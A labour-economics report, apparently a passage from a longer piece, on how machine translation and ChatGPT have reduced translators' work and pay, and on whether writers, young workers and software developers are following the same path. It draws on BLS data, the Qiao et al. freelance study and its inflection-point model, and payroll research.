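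The Bureau's totals include about 53,000 employees in each of 2016, 2023 and 2025. The number of self-employed workers rose from about 15,000 in 2016 to 25,000 in 2023, then fell to 21,000 in 2025, which accounts for nearly all of the decline in the total since 2023. We would expect this pattern if companies cut freelance work first, but estimates of self-employment in so small an occupation are noisy.

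The Financial Times, however, finds that the number of employed translators has fallen markedly in five years, and that their share of all American employment is almost 20% below its peak. Growth in other occupations can also lower that share, but if the number of translators had stayed the same, total employment would have had to rise by 25% to lower it that much. The sources thus agree that the occupation has recently shrunk, but disagree about which workers have left it.

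### Pay above the median and below the average

The Bureau's median wage for interpreters and translators was $60,170 in May 2025, above the $50,980 for all occupations. The Financial Times, by contrast, reports that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time.

The difference between means and medians can explain this. The median is the wage of the worker in the middle, while the mean is raised by a small number of very high salaries. Translation has few such salaries, and in 2024 translators' mean wage was $64,950, only 8% above their median of $59,940. The economy as a whole includes surgeons and chief executives, whose salaries raise the national mean. If that mean was more than 31% above the national median of $49,500, translators' mean wage was below the national mean even though their median was above the national median. If the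 newspaper compared translators' median with the national mean, a gap of just over 21% would be enough. Gaps of this size are plausible for a country with very unequal wages, so the two statements are probably both true.

The medians also show translators losing ground:

| Year | Interpreters and translators | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $46,120 | $37,040 | 25% |
| 2024 | $59,940 | $49,500 | 21% |
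| 2025 | $60,170 | $50,980 | 18% |

Between 2024 and 2025 the occupation's median pay rose by 0.4%, while the national median rose by 3%. None of these figures include the self-employed, so they don't reflect a fall in a freelancer's rate from $5 to $1.50. Lower freelance rates may even raise the occupation's median if they drive poorly paid employees out of it.

### Interpreters and translators in one count

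The Bureau doesn't publish separate job counts for translators and interpreters, so the fall among translators could be several times larger than the joint decline of under 6%, from 78,300 jobs in 2023 to 73,900. For example, using invented figures, if 60% of the 2023 jobs were in interpreting and interpreting then grew by 5%, translation jobs would have fallen by about 22%.

Interpreting has probably held up better than translation. Schools and hospitals provide 22% of the jobs, and they often need someone who can speak to a parent or patient on the spot. American civil rights law requires some institutions, including courts and schools, to provide language services. Most states also require court interpreters to have a certificate, which translators of manuals almost never need. The Bureau already predicted more work for sign language interpreters in its 2016 forecast.

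Interpreters' protection may not last. OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation between English and Italian in May 2024, and institutions that must provide language services might eventually be allowed to use machines. For the period up to 2025, though, the official count probably understates what happened to people who translate text.

### China and Europe

In China, revenue also shrank while the number of people in the industry stayed stable. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' jobs?"; 樊, 2026) reports a June talk in which Peng Tianyang, who heads the translation school at Beijing International Studies University, cited China's 2026 industry report. According to that report, the industry's output fell in 2025, but the number of practitioners grew by 0.9%, to about 6.87 million. That is more than ninety times the American count, so the Chinese definition must be far broader and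 probably includes many people who translate as only part of their job.

Peng cautioned against too much pessimism about the fall in output, because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. If the missing revenue went to those companies, clients are still buying translation but with less human work in it, which is more reassuring for the industry than for translators. Companies now deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks entirely by machine and about 40% through post-editing. Among professional translators, 99.1% work with machines in some form. Among clients, 73% still want in-person interpreters, 60% want written translation, and about 52% want AI translation.

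European institutions have mostly argued for keeping human translators and interpreters. *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* ("What are translators and interpreters still needed for in the age of AI?"), published in the Finnish translation research journal *Mikael*, collects 14 answers from respondents including the European Commission's translation directorate, the language services of the Finnish police and the Association of Finnish Lawyers. The respondents consider human translators and interpreters indispensable, and raise concerns about citizens' rights, data security, service in emergencies and whether language models can develop new terminology.

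Several respondents employ, train or represent translators, so their agreement is unsurprising. Their reasons are strongest where an error could make someone lose a court case or die, and much weaker for a product listing. A public body can also keep a person responsible for every text while buying far fewer hours of that person's time, as already happens with post-editing in the private market.

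## Whether other occupations are following translators

Carl Benedikt Frey told CNN in January 2026 that mass displacement had not happened but was "very likely to follow". On that view, translators were affected earlier than other workers. The Financial Times raises the possibility that translation is a special case, because few other jobs are so close to what a language model does. If Frey is right, work in other occupations should start to shrink as the software gets better at doing it.

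### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

Qiao and colleagues compared translators with web developers on one online freelance platform. They collected the work histories of 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and, as a control group, 6,293 construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could do little to replace or speed up. They matched translators and developers with designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of jobs, which left 2,276 people in the translation comparison and 3,139 in the web development comparison. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the change in each occupation between May–October 2022 and January–October 2023 with the change among the matched designers.

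Relative to the designers, translators took 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. Neither group's trend had differed noticeably from the designers' in the six months before the release. Developers' gains appeared immediately and stayed fairly steady, whereas translators' losses grew during 2023, perhaps because clients needed time to learn whether ChatGPT could replace a translator.

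The directions of these effects are more trustworthy than the percentages. The regressions use logarithms of monthly jobs and earnings, but translators in the full sample took no translation work in about 81% of months, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Qiao and colleagues report 36,416 observations, which is exactly 2,276 people times 16 months, so they kept the months with no work. They don't explain how they took the logarithms. A common solution is to add one first, as Siddiq and Zhang (2026) do with similar data in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*.

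If Qiao and colleagues also added one before taking logarithms, their earnings percentages depend on the unit of currency. The matched translators typically earned about $276 per job, so going from one job in a month to none would lower the logarithm by 5.6. If the whole effect came from extra months with no jobs, the 29.7% loss would mean about six more such months in every hundred. With earnings in cents, the same change would be a 47% loss, and the developers' gain would be 140%. The 9.0% would be a fall in the number of jobs plus one. From the full sample's average of 0.43 jobs a month, that is about 0.13 fewer jobs, or a drop of roughly 30%.

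Other methods give smaller effects in the same direction. The last row of the table comes from *AI and Freelancers* (2025), a conference version of the study. That version weights freelancers by their similarity to the other group, so it keeps many more of them in the analysis.

| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Developers' jobs | Developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
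| Matching, with a separate trend for each market | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
| Synthetic control (a weighted mix of designers) | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |
| Weighting | −4.0% | −11.6% | +3.6% | +32.7% |

### The inflection point

To explain why the same software had opposite effects, Qiao and colleagues use a model of Cournot competition, in which each seller decides how much to supply, knowing that a larger total lowers the price for everyone. Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, from 0 to 1. AI lowers a worker's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. It also shrinks *S*(*a*), the market left to human workers, because some clients use AI instead. If *n* identical workers each supply a quantity *q*ᵢ, the price is:

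*p* = *S*(*a*) − *b*·(*q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ)

Here *b* measures how much extra supply lowers the price. Each worker chooses the quantity that maximises profit, (*p* − (1 − *a*)*c*)·*q*ᵢ. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c* − 2*b*·*q*ᵢ − *b*·(everyone else's supply) = 0

Since the workers are identical, everyone else's supply is (*n* − 1)*q*, and the solution is:

*q*\* = (*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*) / ((*n* + 1)*b*)

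Each worker's profit is *b*·(*q*\*)². Volume and profit rise with *a* as long as *S*′(*a*) + *c* is positive, where *S*′(*a*) is the slope of *S*. The inflection point *a*\* is where *S*′(*a*\*) = −*c*. At that point, a small improvement in AI saves workers as much per job as it takes off the price clients would pay. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster, so there is only one such point.

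For example, let *c* = 40 and *S*(*a*) = 100 − 50*a*². Then *S*′(*a*) = −100*a*, and the inflection point is at *a* = 0.4. Each worker's volume is proportional to 60 + 40*a* − 50*a*². Compared with a world without AI, volume is 13% higher at *a* = 0.4, the same at *a* = 0.8, and 17% lower at *a* = 1. An occupation past its inflection point can therefore lose work with every new model and still have more than before AI arrived. Revenue can start to fall before volume does, because competition passes part of the cost saving on to clients.

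The model implies that an occupation cannot go from losing work back to gaining it as AI improves. But this follows from the assumption that clients leave at an accelerating rate. If the clients most willing to switch left first and the rest insisted on a human, the losses would slow and workers could start to gain again. In translation, courts and hospitals may be among the clients who insist on a human. Qiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model makes no quantitative predictions, so a forecaster cannot use it to locate an occupation's inflection point in advance.

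### Eleven more markets and GPT-4

Qiao and colleagues repeated the comparison for eleven other markets on the platform. Business and professional writers fared much like translators, with 7.6% fewer jobs and 32% lower earnings. Language tutors and interpreters, whom the platform groups together, took 6.9% fewer jobs, but their fall in earnings could be due to chance. The other nine markets gained: information security, financial planning, game design, community management, contract law, project management, data mining, marketing and photography.

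Photographers had the largest increase in jobs, 24%, and their earnings rose by 177%. A text chatbot seems unlikely to have caused this. More likely, construction designers were losing work for an unrelated reason, such as a slowdown in building, which would make every other market look better by comparison. If so, web developers gained less than estimated and translators lost more.

The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 provided a second test. Writers lost more work, translators probably did too, and web developers neither gained nor lost. In information security, financial planning, contract law and community management, the estimates turned from positive to negative. Qiao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 probably took these four markets past their inflection points, but the evidence is weak because none of the declines is significant at the 5% level. As the model predicts, no market went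 from losing work to gaining it. But only three markets had lost work after ChatGPT, so there were few chances to see a reversal.

The data end in October 2023, before AI could do much programming on its own, so testing the model on later, much stronger AI requires other sources.

### Writers, editors and customer service

Writers have followed translators most closely. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% on online platforms. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou that found a smaller effect on the freelance marketplace Upwork. In the first six to eight months after ChatGPT's release, copyeditors, proofreaders and others in text-heavy work won about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less, and the losses were still growing when the data ended.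 The gap between that 5% and the 32% for writers in the other study is another reason not to rely on exact percentages.

The loss of value that experienced translators describe is also spreading to other occupations. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers with the best records lost the most work, and Qiao and colleagues found the same for experienced translators. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers until March 2026 and measured how well their skills and prices predicted who got hired. In the job categories most exposed to AI, the importance of education, experience and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to an unexposed category, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. These changes are modest but have grown over time, and they resemble those in post-editing.

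The evidence on customer service is mixed. In Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026), a vice president of the recruitment platform Zhaopin says openings in editing and customer service have shrunk since ChatGPT's release. But the commentator Vivek Haldar cites an analysis in which customer service postings have been rising.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

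The best-known evidence on employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll records of several million American workers. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

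Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so this is not mass displacement. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. This resembles translation in the 2010s, when machine translation mainly kept new jobs from being created. But base pay has not adjusted the way post-editing rates have. AI also seems to be hurting young employees in these occupations, whereas on freelance platforms it has hurt experienced people most.

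Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but complements knowledge they gain through practice. An employer can still use an experienced employee's judgement in many parts of a business, whereas a client who orders a translation from a stranger online is buying only the text.

It is unclear how much of the gap AI has caused. Among young workers, employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 18 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that difference, and adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. Education may be a separate explanation, or AI may affect graduate occupations more because language models are good at much of what colleges teach. Some of the gap also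 appeared before ChatGPT was released. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, and are less evident where they use it as an assistant, which is evidence that AI is a cause. However, the 2025 review reports effects of less than 1% in Denmark.

### Have software developers passed the inflection point?

Software developers are the hardest test of the model because AI has improved quickly at their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on one set of software engineering tasks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Qiao and colleagues explained web developers' gains by describing ChatGPT as useful for checking code and finding functions. The conference paper warned that ChatGPT could eventually displace programmers. By mid-2026, the Financial Times described experienced developers who wrote little or no code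 by hand and spent more time coordinating teams and AI agents.

Developers as a whole do not seem to have reached that stage. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) finds that employment in programming-intensive jobs kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly, even after adjusting for slowdowns in the industries where coders work. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that software development's share of job postings rose between January 2025 and June 2026 in most of the large economies it studied, though not in Germany or France. In the United States, software postings rose by about 15% from February 2025 while all postings fell by about 7%, according to Freelancer's *Is AI replacing software developers* (2026). Freelancer sells developers' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its figures agree with Hiring Lab's.

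If developers had passed their inflection point, better models should have reduced demand for them in 2025 and 2026. Instead, demand seems to have recovered. This isn't conclusive, because the boom in AI investment may have created enough software work to hide losses elsewhere, and not every job posting leads to a hire. The slowdown that Crane and Soto found is also hard to reconcile with the earlier freelance result, since it began just when web developers were supposedly gaining from ChatGPT. Either freelancers and employees fared differently, or the construction designers were a poor comparison group.

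Junior developers may already have passed the inflection point. Haldar cites the payroll study as evidence that their employment has fallen steeply. The model treats everyone in an occupation as identical, so it cannot represent a difference between junior and senior developers. But people who mostly write routine code may reach an inflection point years before people who decide what to build.

### What might make translation unrepresentative

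The Financial Times argues that the outcome depends on which part of a job AI takes over. In its account, experienced developers spent less time typing code, a laborious way of carrying out a design, and gained time for more rewarding work. Translators lost the creative part of their job, working out how to convey meaning in another language, and kept the checking. This explanation fits what both groups report, but it is hard to use for forecasting because people tend to decide which part of a job is the core after seeing what is left for them to do. Before coding agents, many programmers would probably have said that writing code was the core of their job. If AI also becomes good at designing software, developers could end up checking its designs as translators check its drafts.

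Demand for software has also been far more elastic than demand for translation. According to TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, but total software output grew even faster, so the number of developers grew too. TPRI therefore expects a further 50% productivity gain to add jobs. Spending on translation, by contrast, lagged behind inflation in the 2010s. This difference in demand is probably the strongest reason to expect developers to do better than translators, but it may not last. TPRI points out that jobs making cloth, steel and cars also grew for decades while machines reduced the labour each product needed, and then disappeared in large numbers. A productivity gain much larger than 50% would also require a much larger increase in demand to add jobs.

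Freelance work is easier to cut than salaried jobs, partly because an employee usually does a mix of tasks and AI can take over only some of them. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, examines companies that were buying work on online marketplaces before ChatGPT was released. These companies cut the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. For each dollar they cut from marketplace spending, the companies that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents more on AI.

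Some of these companies would have stopped using freelancers anyway, and Stevens cannot see what they spent on staff to run the AI. But the marketplaces also sell programming, design and marketing, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the decline. Freelancers in other fields may therefore follow translators sooner than salaried staff whose work is closer to translation.

Legal responsibility protects some occupations more than it protects most translators. Auditors and doctors are personally responsible for their decisions, while almost anyone may translate a manual. Contract lawyers on the freelance platform took 13% more jobs after ChatGPT's release, which fits this explanation, although photographers gained more without any such protection. Even where a qualified person must sign the work, a law firm could keep its partners and hire fewer of the juniors who used to write first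 drafts. That would match the pattern among young workers in the payroll data.

The speed of progress may matter as much as any of these differences. Machine translation improved gradually enough for translators to specialise, retire or move to other work, and the occupation's growth slowed long before its numbers fell. In about a year, AI went from failing most of a set of software engineering tasks to completing most of them. Companies usually adopt a technology more slowly than it improves, which gives workers more time to adjust. But if adoption keeps pace with the technology, an occupation could go from gaining work to losing it between one annual job count and the next.
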